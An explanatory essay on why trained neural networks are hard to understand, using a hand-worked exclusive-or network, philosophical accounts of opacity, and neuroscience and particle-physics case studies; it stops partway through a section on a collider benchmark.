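# What engineers know and do not know about how a trained neural network reaches its outputs

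## What is known about a trained network and what is missing

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through layers of arithmetic units. Programmers choose the number of units and how they connect, but they do not write the rules that lead from input to output. Instead, an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until its outputs match a large stock of examples. Deep networks, which have many layers, now run chatbots and recognize objects in photos.

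The people who build a trained neural network can look up any number inside it, but they usually cannot explain, in terms a person could follow, how it got from a particular input to its output. Writers on the subject call this opacity, or the black box problem, and they disagree about exactly what is missing and how much it matters.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, each of them 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, introduces the subject with a network that computes it:

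y = w · max(Wx + b, 0) + c

Here x is the pair of inputs (x₁, x₂) and y is the output. W is a two-by-two grid of numbers, all equal to 1. The other numbers are b = (0, −1), w = (1, −2) and c = 0. The max operation turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Written out unit by unit, the whole network is three lines long:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)
h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

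There are only four possible inputs, so it takes a minute to run them all.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sums before the max | h₁, h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The table shows how the network reaches its output. The unit h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, and the unit h₂ stays at zero unless both are. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are 1. Someone who knows this can predict the output without doing the arithmetic, and can also predict that deleting h₂ would make the network wrongly return 2 for the input (1, 1).

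This example covers most of the field's vocabulary. The *architecture* is the fixed plan: two inputs, two units in the middle, one output, and the connections between them. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers on the connections, four in W and two in w. The constants in b and c are *biases*, and the weights and biases together are the network's nine *parameters*. In the general pattern described in *Neural Networks* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a bias, and usually applies a non-linear function, such as the max, to the total. The result is the unit's *activation*. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. A *forward pass* is one run of the arithmetic from input to output, so each row of the table is a forward pass.

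The network needs the middle units because the effect of x₂ depends on x₁. Raising x₂ has to raise the output when x₁ is 0 and lower it when x₁ is 1, which a single fixed weight on x₂ cannot do. The best a purely linear formula can do is return 0.5 for every input, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit of the kind then in use could compute the function. The middle layer solves this by mapping the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same pair of activations, after which a linear formula can compute the output.

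### How training sets the weights

The textbook's authors simply wrote those nine numbers down. Nobody could do that for a network with billions of parameters, so engineers start from small random weights and let a procedure improve them. The procedure needs a measure of how wrong the network currently is, which engineers call the *loss*. For exclusive-or the chapter uses the average squared error over the four inputs:

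J(θ) = ¼ Σ (target − output)²

The symbol θ stands for all the parameters at once. With the weights above the loss is 0. For a formula that always returns 0.5 it is 0.25. One step of *gradient descent*, the usual learning rule, is then

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇J(θ_old)

The gradient ∇J lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Engineers choose the learning rate η, a small positive number. Each parameter therefore moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times.

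A worked step shows something about what training does to explanations. Suppose w were (1, −1) instead of (1, −2), with everything else as before. The network would then return 1 for the input 1, 1, and the loss would be 0.25. One step with η = 0.1 changes all nine parameters:

| Parameters | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Two weights into h₁ | 1, 1 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Two weights into h₂ | 1, 1 | 1.05, 1.05 |
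| Biases b | 0, −1 | −0.05, −0.95 |
| Output weights w | 1, −1 | 0.9, −1.05 |
| Output bias c | 0 | −0.05 |

The step lowers the loss from 0.25 to about 0.10, but it also makes the units harder to describe. The activation of h₂ is now 0.1 when only one input is on, so it no longer cleanly picks out "both", and h₁ no longer exactly counts the inputs that are on. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that gradient descent would usually not find clean whole-number weights like the ones in the example, and that the weights it does find depend on the random values it started from.

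The training examples specify what the output should be for each input, but not what h₁ or h₂ should compute, which is why engineers call the middle layers *hidden* layers. A programmer can usually say what a given line of their own conventional program is for, but no one assigned functions to the hidden units of a trained network, so there is no designer's intention to consult.

### The same arithmetic at full size

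A forward pass through the exclusive-or network takes twelve multiplications and additions, two for each of its six weights. Large networks also need about two operations per weight. A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If it has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them, it performs about 200 billion operations for each token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need over 6,000 years to produce one token and more than three million years to produce a reply of 500 tokens.

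Language models have more elaborate architectures than the three-line network above, but they still do arithmetic, and anyone who has the weights can have the computer print every step. In engineering, a black box is a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs, so a network running on one's own machine is not literally a black box.

The printout does not help much. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar predicament. A powerful enough computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, but its owner would end up with only "a mountain of computer tape" and would still have to find turbulence or temperature in it. Those are properties of the water as a whole, and someone needs to have the concepts before the tape is useful.

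The useful description of the exclusive-or network was "count the ones, and take off two if both are on". A *route* is a description like this one, which a person can follow from a particular input to the network's output. Nobody has a route for most outputs of a large language model. Some outputs may have no route short enough for a person to hold in mind, and we can't tell from the size of the printout whether that is so.

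### Who knows what

Engineers can have a trained network's connections, the activation of every unit on any input, the learning rule and the whole training history, and still not understand the network. Gao and Ganguli (2015) make this point in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*. How much of this information is available also depends on the person. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine name three things that can keep a person from understanding how an AI system works. The designers may hide details for commercial or privacy reasons, the person may lack the background, or the system may be too complex. How much the designers hide varies a lot from model to model.

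| | Outsider, closed model | Outsider, public weights | Outsider, public data and code too | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights, and activations on any input | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and code | What the developer chooses to publish | Usually incomplete | Yes | Yes |
| Saved copies from during training | No | Rarely | For some models | Yes, if it kept them |
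| Route from an input to its output | Usually missing | Usually missing | Usually missing | Usually missing |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a closed model. Customers send it text and get text back, but Anthropic keeps the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis were closed. The developers of the next four had released the weights or promised to.

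Public weights let anyone with the hardware run the forward pass, record any activation, and change a weight to see what happens. But they don't include a record of how they were produced. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

A few projects publish nearly everything about their models. Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre developed the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, which comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its training data, code, weights and methods are public, and version 1.5 appeared in 2026. The non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) released the *Olmo 3* family of models in November 2025, which lets researchers trace a model back to its training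 data.

Ai2 went further on 30 November 2026 with *Olmicro*, five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The release includes every checkpoint (a copy of the network saved partway through training) and the full state of the training run. Ai2 explained that researchers often get only a language model's final weights, without the checkpoints, data or code they need to work out how the model developed.

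Openness affects who can examine a model, but it does much less to fill in the bottom row of the table, the route to the output. Secrecy is not the main obstacle, because developers of closed models have always had everything in the other rows and still mostly can't explain their models' outputs.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Most later philosophical discussion of opacity starts from Humphreys's definition. He was arguing against two philosophers who thought that computer simulations raised few new philosophical problems. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if and only if some epistemically relevant element of it is unknown to X at t. Roughly, an element is epistemically relevant if it bears on why anyone should accept the result. Humphreys left the details to depend on the kind of process.

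Under this definition, whether a process is opaque depends on the person and the time. The exclusive-or network is opaque to someone who has never seen it, but not once they have worked through the four rows. A refrigerator is opaque to most of its owners but transparent to a repair engineer. With large language models, Schliesser (2026) points out in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, neither the users nor the engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and he doubts that they always could afterwards.

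A process can also stop being opaque over time without changing. Humphreys considers a simulation that researchers can currently run only by brute computation. He writes that if mathematicians found an exact solution to its equations, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Calling a network opaque therefore means that it is opaque to particular people at a particular time.

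Humphreys also defined a stronger condition. A process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. He thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans because they run too fast and involve too many steps for any person or group to retrace in practice. If each of the 200 billion operations that produce a token is a relevant element, language models are essentially opaque to everyone.

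But it is not obvious that each of them is. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader treats a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to bother with. Likewise, someone who knows that h₂ responds only to "both" does not need to remember that its bias is −1. Whether details of large networks can be left out in the same way is partly an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about opacity is over this question.

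Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some cases of opacity, including some in machine learning, do not arise from any limitation in the people involved. This seems compatible with the wording of Humphreys's definition, because something hidden from everybody is also hidden from each person. But it counts against the idea that people could always overcome opacity with better training or more patience.

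Schliesser also complains that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorders that let investigators trace an aircraft crash to its cause. He is right about customers of closed models. But someone who has the weights can rerun the same computation and log every activation, which gives them a better record than any crash investigator has. They still have to interpret that log, which is the same problem as reading Weinberg's tape.

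### Two distinctions

People can mean different things when they call a network opaque. One is *prediction opacity*, being unable to say why a trained network gives the output it does for an input. Another is *learning opacity*, being unable to say how training on the data produced these weights. Facchini and Termine similarly distinguish the data, the machinery that learns from the data, and the resulting model, each of which they say can be opaque in its own right.

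The exclusive-or network shows that prediction opacity and learning opacity can occur separately. If training had happened to produce the textbook's weights, anyone could explain each output but might still have no idea why training ended with those weights. Other weights give the same results. For example, multiplying the weights going into h₁ by ten and dividing the weight coming out of it by ten leaves every output unchanged. In the worked training step, by contrast, the update formula accounts for every change to the nine numbers, but the resulting network is harder to explain than the one before.

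A release like Olmicro gives researchers what they need to study learning in detail, but a complete set of checkpoints only records what happened to the weights, and researchers still have to work out why. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) reports Humphreys's view, from his later writing, that people build the hardware, software and architecture, while the computer constructs the details of the network's internal representations. Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic about what this does to science, because scientists keep control over other important parts of the process. Ratti may well be right, but scientists can control those parts without knowing how the network reaches its outputs.

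The other distinction is between understanding a network and understanding what it predicts. Suppose a stairwell lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. The exclusive-or network predicts this lamp perfectly, and its method is fully understood. It counts the raised switches and subtracts two if both are up. The lamp's circuit does no counting. Two wires run between the switches, and the lamp lights when both switches connect to the same wire. Someone could therefore understand the network completely without knowing how the lamp is wired.

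Facchini and Termine call difficulty in understanding the AI system itself *access opacity*. They use *link opacity* for cases where the system conveys too little about the phenomenon it models. Their example is a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease. Computer scientists usually consider a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests, transparent and a deep network opaque. The biologist will probably find both equally opaque, since neither helps explain how the mutations cause the disease. According to Facchini and Termine, researchers who study human vision even regard deep networks as more transparent than models made of explicit rules, because the networks help explain how something built roughly like a brain could see at all.

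## The view that the learned function is the missing piece

Neuroscientists want the kind of records that engineers have of their networks. Gao and Ganguli imagined that experimenters could measure every connection in a brain circuit, the activity of every neuron in it while the animal behaves, and every change in the connections as the animal learns. They asked how neuroscientists would use these measurements to understand the circuit. Artificial networks seemed a good place to practise, because engineers can already run almost any experiment on them. But in 2015 Gao and Ganguli thought that nobody had even a suitable benchmark for understanding these networks.

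They borrowed a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a physical theory if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Physicists can say a lot about how a particular fluid will flow without solving the Navier-Stokes equations that govern it. By the same standard, a simulation of a brain circuit that included every ion channel would not provide understanding if running it were the only way to predict the animal's behaviour.

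The exclusive-or network passes this test easily. For large networks, Gao and Ganguli could point to a few general results. Theorists could already say how the complexity of the functions a network can compute grows with its number of layers, and that the main obstacles in training are saddle points rather than local minima. At a saddle point, the slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. These results cover whole classes of networks, but they don't show what a particular trained network will do with a particular kind of input.

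### What the builders do not know

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the missing piece is the function a network has learned. *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) discusses networks that predict how neurons respond to a stimulus, or what movement a pattern of brain activity will produce. She argues that the builders of such a network know the algorithm that made it, but not the mathematical function from inputs to outputs that it ended up computing. They most wanted to know this function, because they hope it approximates what the neurons themselves compute.

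She explains why not knowing the learned function is a problem by using a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt that is very close to Feynman's. A theory is *intelligible* to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic qualitative consequences without performing exact calculations. An oracle that always predicted correctly but gave no hint of how would not be intelligible in this sense. De Regt and Dieks (2003) stress in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that the criterion depends on context, so a theory that one generation finds unintelligible may become intelligible to the next.

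The criterion is worded with "if", not "only if". The review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes this to mean that theories might be intelligible in other ways, for example without any qualitative reasoning. Chirimuuta needs the stronger "only if" reading because she treats failing the test as a sign that a model is unintelligible. This is an extra assumption, though it seems reasonable for her cases.

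She also borrows from Kathleen Creel, another philosopher. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things that a person might know about a program:

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Climate models can lose it when programmers add patches that make the model work but have no basis in theory.
- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Cosmologists used two standard software packages without noticing certain coding errors until a team compared their results.
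- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, for example, and nobody could find that fault by reading the code.

A person can have any one of these three kinds of transparency without the others. For the exclusive-or network, functional transparency means knowing that it counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are on. Structural transparency means knowing how the nine parameters implement this calculation. A log of one forward pass, together with the machine it ran on, gives run transparency.

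Chirimuuta says she has to reframe functional transparency slightly to apply it to trained networks, because their builders do know one algorithm, the one used for training. Creel had already made most of this adjustment. She points out that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one the system learns, and concludes that people lack functional transparency for what a deep network has learned.

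Creel writes about algorithms, while Chirimuuta writes about the function from inputs to outputs. Someone can know the function perfectly without knowing the algorithm, because different algorithms can compute the same function. For two binary inputs, counting the ones and subtracting two if both are 1 gives the same four outputs as checking whether the inputs differ. With a network that adds numbers, everybody knows the intended function in advance and only the algorithm is unknown. Chirimuuta's argument fits best where nobody knows the function either, as in her two case studies.

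### Predicting an arm movement

The first case is about the motor cortex, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. Researchers can implant electrodes there and use a program called a *decoder* to turn the recorded activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades they could do this with a very simple decoder, the population vector, which dates from 1986. It assumes that every neuron has a preferred direction and fires fastest when the person intends to move that way:

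firing rate = b + m cos(angle between intended and preferred direction)

Here b is the neuron's average firing rate and m is how far the rate rises and falls around that average. To decode a movement, the program gives each neuron an arrow that points in its preferred direction and has a length equal to its firing rate, then adds up the arrows. Suppose there are four neurons, all with the same b and m.

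| Preferred direction | Firing rate (spikes per second) | Arrow (right, up) |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | (0, 5) |
| Down | 45 | (0, −45) |
| Left | 35 | (−35, 0) |
| Right | 15 | (15, 0) |
| Sum | | (−20, −40) |

The decoder predicts a movement down and to the left, about 27 degrees from straight down. Anyone can see the rough direction without doing the sum. They can also see that the movement will swing further left if the left neuron fires faster, and that it won't change if every neuron fires ten more spikes per second, because the extra arrows cancel out.

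One can even see how the decoder will go wrong. It assumes that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread, but in the motor cortex they are not. Adding a fifth neuron that prefers right would pull the predictions to the right. Chirimuuta reports that this bias does little harm when the decoder drives a cursor in real time, presumably because the user sees the cursor drift and corrects for it.

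In 2006 researchers introduced the Kalman filter, which still assumes a linear relationship between neural activity and movement. It combines each new reading with a prediction of where the movement was heading, so that noise in the recordings doesn't make the cursor jitter. Later decoders used recurrent neural networks, whose feedback loops let earlier inputs affect later outputs. These networks learn to map recordings directly to intended movements, without being given a description of what the neurons represent. In experiments, users reached their targets faster with them than with a Kalman filter, and the networks also handled day-to-day changes in the recordings better. When Chirimuuta wrote, Kalman filters were in use in human trials, but recurrent networks had not yet been proven there, partly because they needed so much computing power.

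If a recurrent network is given the same four firing rates, its builder has to run it to find out what will happen if the left neuron speeds up. The effect may depend on how fast the other neurons are firing, just as the effect of x₂ depended on x₁ in the exclusive-or network, and on what came in a moment earlier. Running the network gives an answer for this case, but the builder may have no idea whether the same answer holds for the next one. Chirimuuta takes this comparison from Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2019), in *The Roles of Supervised Machine Learning in Systems Neuroscience*. They are more optimistic, and suggest using an accurate network as a benchmark to find out how much a simple model is missing.

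### Predicting what a visual neuron will do

Models of the visual system have a similar history. Early models of neurons in the retina and primary visual cortex add up the light in one part of the neuron's field of view, subtract the light in another part, and convert the total into a firing rate. It is easy to see that more light in the first part should raise the predicted response. These models worked fairly well for dots and bars of light in the laboratory, but not for natural images. Later models added simple formulas for how neurons affect each other. In the 1992 normalization model, for example, neurons with different preferences reduce each other's responses. These later models did not work well enough on natural images either.

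Convolutional networks, the type behind the breakthroughs in computer object recognition, did much better. One group trained them on the responses of retinal neurons to 25 minutes of moving images. Even when the training images were only white noise, like the snow on an untuned television, the network predicted the neurons' responses to natural scenes fairly well, which the older models could not do. Another group got similar improvements for the primary visual cortex.

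The researchers in these studies used neural networks because a large enough network can approximate almost any function from stimulus to response. They did not intend the networks as maps of the brain, and the units do not stand for neurons. This is why it matters so much to Chirimuuta that the function is only implicit in the weights. Given a simple formula, a neuroscientist can ask why neurons would compute that function rather than another, and perhaps answer that it encodes natural scenes efficiently. A trained network predicts the response but gives the neuroscientist no explicit function to ask about.

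### Four sources of intelligibility

Chirimuuta lists four characteristics that made the old models intelligible. *Visualizability* means that a model comes with a picture of how neurons might be connected to produce the responses. A network also has a diagram, but it isn't a diagram of the brain. *Theoretical articulation* means that the model makes explicit assumptions about what the neurons encode. *Linearity* means that the output changes in proportion to the input, so the effect of a change is easy to guess. *Functional transparency*, in her version, means that the scientist can read the function from the model.

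She argues that the networks lack all four for the same reason that they predict so well. They are accurate because they closely fit a complicated nonlinear function, and such a fit won't be linear, easy to draw, or easy to connect with a theory. The older models have all four because their fit is only rough. She calls this a trade-off between prediction and understanding. She expects it where the relationships are complex and nonlinear and where scientists want predictions that work outside the laboratory, but she doesn't claim that it holds everywhere in science.

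Her view has the odd result that the less accurate models give more understanding, which she accepts. She thinks understanding does not require a true account, because nature is too complicated for people to grasp without simplification and some distortion. De Regt holds a similar view. For him, a phenomenon is understood if it has an explanation that is consistent, fits the evidence and rests on an intelligible theory. One objection, raised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that a made-up story could meet those conditions.

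### Would it help to write the function out?

Chirimuuta thinks it unlikely that anyone will find a way to extract the function from the network, and she argues that even if someone did, the trade-off would remain. The equation would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old models, so a neuroscientist could not look at it and see what would happen if one variable changed.

This is probably right about many networks, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the function is the missing piece, because in one sense we already have the function. The three-line formula for the exclusive-or network is its function, and anyone with the weights of a large network can write out a much longer formula of the same general kind. Scientists are missing a description of the function that they can reason with, and by Chirimuuta's own account an explicit equation might not be one.

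Her reasons for expecting the equation to be useless are also weaker than they look. A population vector for 300 neurons has 300 terms, but it's as easy to reason about as one for four neurons because every term follows the same rule. She counts the normalization model as intelligible even though it is nonlinear. A reader couldn't understand an equation with a large number of terms that affect each other in no regular way. Trained networks may well be like that, but researchers have found short descriptions of some circuits inside them, so it seems one has to check each network individually.

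She concludes only that even a fully analyzed network would be less intelligible than a simple hand-written model. That is hard to deny, but a neuroscientist could agree and still learn more about the brain from the network.

### Understanding the model and understanding the brain

Crook and Kästner, two philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, give roughly this reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*. They grant that simple models are easier to understand, "perhaps tautologically so". But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and they do not necessarily learn more about it from a model that is easier to understand. In the stairwell lamp example, understanding the exclusive-or network completely gave no understanding of the lamp's wiring. Conversely, partly understanding a model of the brain might be enough to learn a lot about the brain.

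Their example has two people trying to predict a quantity that depends on five factors. Bob's model is x₁ + x₂. He understands it perfectly and can do it in his head, but it predicts badly because it leaves out three of the factors. Alice's model covers all five, and in her head she uses

0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Alice sometimes mixes up the multipliers and always forgets the fifth factor, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the phenomenon better, although Bob understands his model better.

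The example shows that a person can have one kind of understanding without the other. But Alice's model is a short weighted sum, so it has the linearity that Chirimuuta says makes models intelligible. Alice knows without calculating that the prediction goes up when x₃ does. Partial knowledge is riskier when the factors interact. Someone who remembers only that the exclusive-or network counts the ones gets three of the four rows right but expects 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are on. A big network could have a great many such exceptions, and nobody would know where they were.

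Crook and Kästner split the opacity of networks into two problems. An explanation isn't *given*, because nobody wrote the function, and it may not be *simple* once somebody finds it. They think research can solve the first problem and scientists can accept the second. They propose training a network on a task that animals perform, comparing its behaviour with theirs, and working out its internal structure. Researchers would then turn that structure into hypotheses about the brain and test them with ordinary experiments. They admit that working out the internal structure is the most uncertain step.

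I find their other argument more convincing, that scientists rarely get their understanding from one model.

Kozachkov and colleagues, for example, trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory, some with and some without a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of connections. Both kinds withstood distraction, but the networks with the mechanism were more robust to losing connections, and their activity looked more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. Neuroscientists can learn something from this about what the mechanism might be for without writing out the function of either network.

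### Accurate predictions from the wrong function

Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that an accurate network represents something real. Chirimuuta says it is reasonable to assume that models which predict neural responses better do so because they better represent what the neurons compute. If that is wrong, extracting the learned function might reveal little about the brain.

There is some evidence against this view. The science magazine Nautilus describes a 2020 study in which Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin fitted flexible models to artificial data produced by a known process. Sometimes the models that predicted best were the furthest from that process. In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2026) reports that Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a network on them.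 The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to give the forces, the implied law of gravity differed from one part of the data to another. Someone who wrote out that network's function would find a collection of rules of thumb rather than Newton's law.

Zador thinks the missing piece is compression. A good theory is short enough that a person can run it in their head and apply it to new problems. A network does not have to be that short. This view is close to Feynman's test, but it also helps explain why an equation with thousands of unrelated terms would disappoint people.

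In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) worry about two large models recently published in *Nature*. One predicts activity in the visual cortex of mice, and the other, Centaur, predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Critics found that Centaur sometimes predicts accurately even without information about the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of choices, which is not how people decide. Pavlick described the general worry in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026): "You can't explain one black box with another black box." She and Serre still expect research on the inside of networks to produce hypotheses that neuroscientists can test, even if the brain turns out to work differently.

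Serre and Pavlick, like Zador, compare today's models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets well with circles upon circles but was false. The comparison is slightly awkward because Ptolemy's astronomers had an intelligible theory, though not a true one. They could reason about their circles and see roughly when a planet would appear to reverse direction. With a deep network, scientists may have neither an intelligible theory nor a true one, and extracting the learned function only helps them get an intelligible one.

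To compare a network with the brain, researchers usually fit a further set of weights that turns the network's activations into predicted brain responses. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, point out that people may understand the network but not this mapping. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has made a related point about opaque models in general.

### Accurate models that people can read

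The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that accurate models don't have to be harder to understand. As Chirimuuta reports her case, much simpler models, including linear ones, are as accurate as deep networks for some decisions affecting the public. Rudin and her colleagues also built image classifiers with constraints that make them easier to interpret, and these did about as well as ordinary ones. Chirimuuta replies that this has little bearing on neuroscience. An image classifier can show which part of a picture led to its answer, but someone asking what a neuron computes needs a different kind of explanation.

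In November 2026, *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reported a test much closer to her own subject. AI agents wrote models directly in code, without any training. The agents could try a model, see its score and revise it, but they had to choose the computations themselves. On 13 tasks with a known method, such as sorting and multiplication, the best agent's networks got every test question right. For the greatest common divisor, the agent built Euclid's method of repeated subtraction out of three units. The results were cruder on the four language tasks, which have no known method to copy. On one of them, the agent did no better than always giving the most common answer.

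The same group then tried to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. After 600 rounds, the agents had an 865-line program built from 14 explicit computations, such as measuring the contrast between colours or how sharply a contour bends. Most of the improvement came in the first nine rounds, when the agents rediscovered filters and normalization much like those in older models of the visual cortex. The researchers then tested the program on scans from a different dataset, scoring it by the correlation between predicted and measured responses, where 1 would be perfect.

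| Model | Early visual cortex | Ventral visual cortex (higher areas) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single older readable model | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Program written by the agents | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| AlexNet, a trained network from 2012 | About the same as the program | 0.391 |

This counts against a fixed trade-off, at least in early visual cortex, where a readable program did as well as a trained network. In the higher areas the trained network was still clearly ahead, and that network, AlexNet, is an old one. The comparison also differs somewhat from Chirimuuta's, because brain scans average over many neurons. The program is also only part of the model. It produces 9,996 numbers for each picture, and a linear regression fits the weights that turn those numbers into predicted responses. People can read the program's 14 computations but can't take in all of those weights.

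To check that the program was understandable, Mehta and colleagues had fresh sessions of an AI agent rebuild it from a 185-word summary. The rebuilt versions scored 0.451 on the original dataset, compared with 0.488 for the program itself. So a short paragraph can convey most of what the program does to a language model with a lot of prior knowledge about vision. To apply de Regt's criterion, someone would have to give the summary to neuroscientists and see whether they can predict, without running the program, how its output will change from one picture to another.

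## The view that what the network learned may lie outside human concepts

The agents' 865-line program measured things that vision scientists already had names for, such as contrast and the bend of a contour. Training does not limit a network to such quantities. Chirimuuta worries that nobody can read the learned function from the network. The philosopher of science Florian Boge thinks scientists could face a worse problem, because a network might succeed by using properties of the data for which nobody has a concept yet. Scientists would then not even know what to look for.

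### Symbols with and without meanings

Boge starts from what the parts of a scientific model stand for. One of his examples is the damped oscillator, such as a weight that bounces on a spring while friction slows it down:

x″ + γx′ + ω²x = 0

Here x is the weight's distance from its resting position, x′ and x″ are its speed and acceleration, γ reflects the friction, and ω sets how fast the weight bounces. With new meanings for every symbol, the same equation can describe a chemical whose concentration swings around a baseline, or a population that grows and shrinks. In each case a scientist can point to γ and reason that a larger value will make the swings die out sooner.

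Boge (2024) points out in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that researchers do not use a network's weights and biases in this way. The inputs of the exclusive-or network could be two switches in a stairwell, or two statements that are true or false, and the meaning of the output changes to match. But the bias of −1 doesn't stand for anything in either case. People can use the predictions without knowing what any of the numbers mean. Boge concludes that a network's meaning comes entirely from how people conceive of its inputs and outputs.

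He is not criticising networks for being unrealistic, since an unrealistic model can still be informative. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation has black and white dots on a board that move if too few of their neighbours are the same colour. Real people and cities are nothing like this, but each part of the model stands for something, so it can show how mild preferences might produce segregated neighbourhoods.

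According to Boge, a scientist who wants to learn about the world from a network has to decide what the inputs and outputs stand for, work out what the trained network represents, and then use other knowledge to connect that to a mechanism. With the stairwell lamp, the scientist would label the inputs as switches, notice that the outputs match exclusive-or, and use knowledge of wiring to think of a circuit that behaves that way.

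### How it learned and what it learned

Boge divides the opacity of networks into two dimensions. *H-opacity* is not knowing how training turns the data into this particular function. *W-opacity* is not knowing what the network learned, meaning which properties of the data its success depends on. W-opacity is narrower than prediction opacity, since a physicist might find out that a network relies on the mass of a certain particle and still not know how its layers compute that mass.

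He argues that h-opacity and w-opacity are independent because researchers can investigate either one while ignoring the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, for example, measured how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and the desired output during training. They reported that the layers first gained information about the output and later lost information about the input. Other researchers found that this depends on which non-linear function the units use. The work was about learning, and its data were artificial patterns that could have represented almost anything.

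Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek did the reverse with simulated particle collisions, studying a network without looking inside it. They reweighted the data so that one physical quantity, such as a particle's mass, no longer carried any information, and checked how much worse the network became at spotting a hypothetical new particle. For one version of the particle, the network did no better than guessing once the mass information was removed. For another, it still did somewhat better than guessing until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the debris flew off.

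Boge claims that w-opacity is new with deep learning. Programmers of a climate simulation start from a model of the climate, so whatever makes the simulation succeed is already in the program they wrote, whereas people who build a network start from data and use training to find what matters. Anders Søgaard denies that this opacity is unique to deep networks, and Boge grants that his worries may extend to other machine-learning methods that fit very flexible functions.

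### The particle-physics benchmark

Boge's main example of a network finding useful properties on its own comes from *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson, 2014). Physicists at a collider look for rare collisions that produce a new particle (signal) among a huge number that do not (background). In the paper's main test, the simulated signal collisions produced hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons, and the background collisions produced pairs of top quarks. Both leave the same kinds of debris in the detector, so a program has to tell them apart by how the debris moves.

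The programs could use two kinds of input. The 21 *low-level features* are close to what the detector measures. They include the momentum and direction of each piece of debris, the momentum that seems to be missing, and tags for jets of particles that probably came from a bottom quark. The seven *high-level features* are masses that physicists calculate from these measurements. If a particle breaks up into two pieces, B and C, physicists can work out its mass m from their energies E and momenta p:

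m² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

In units where the speed of light is 1, two very light pieces with energies of 62.5 each give a mass of 125 if they fly in opposite directions, because their momenta cancel. If they fly in the same direction, the mass is 0. The mass therefore depends on energies and angles together, so no single measurement is enough to determine it.

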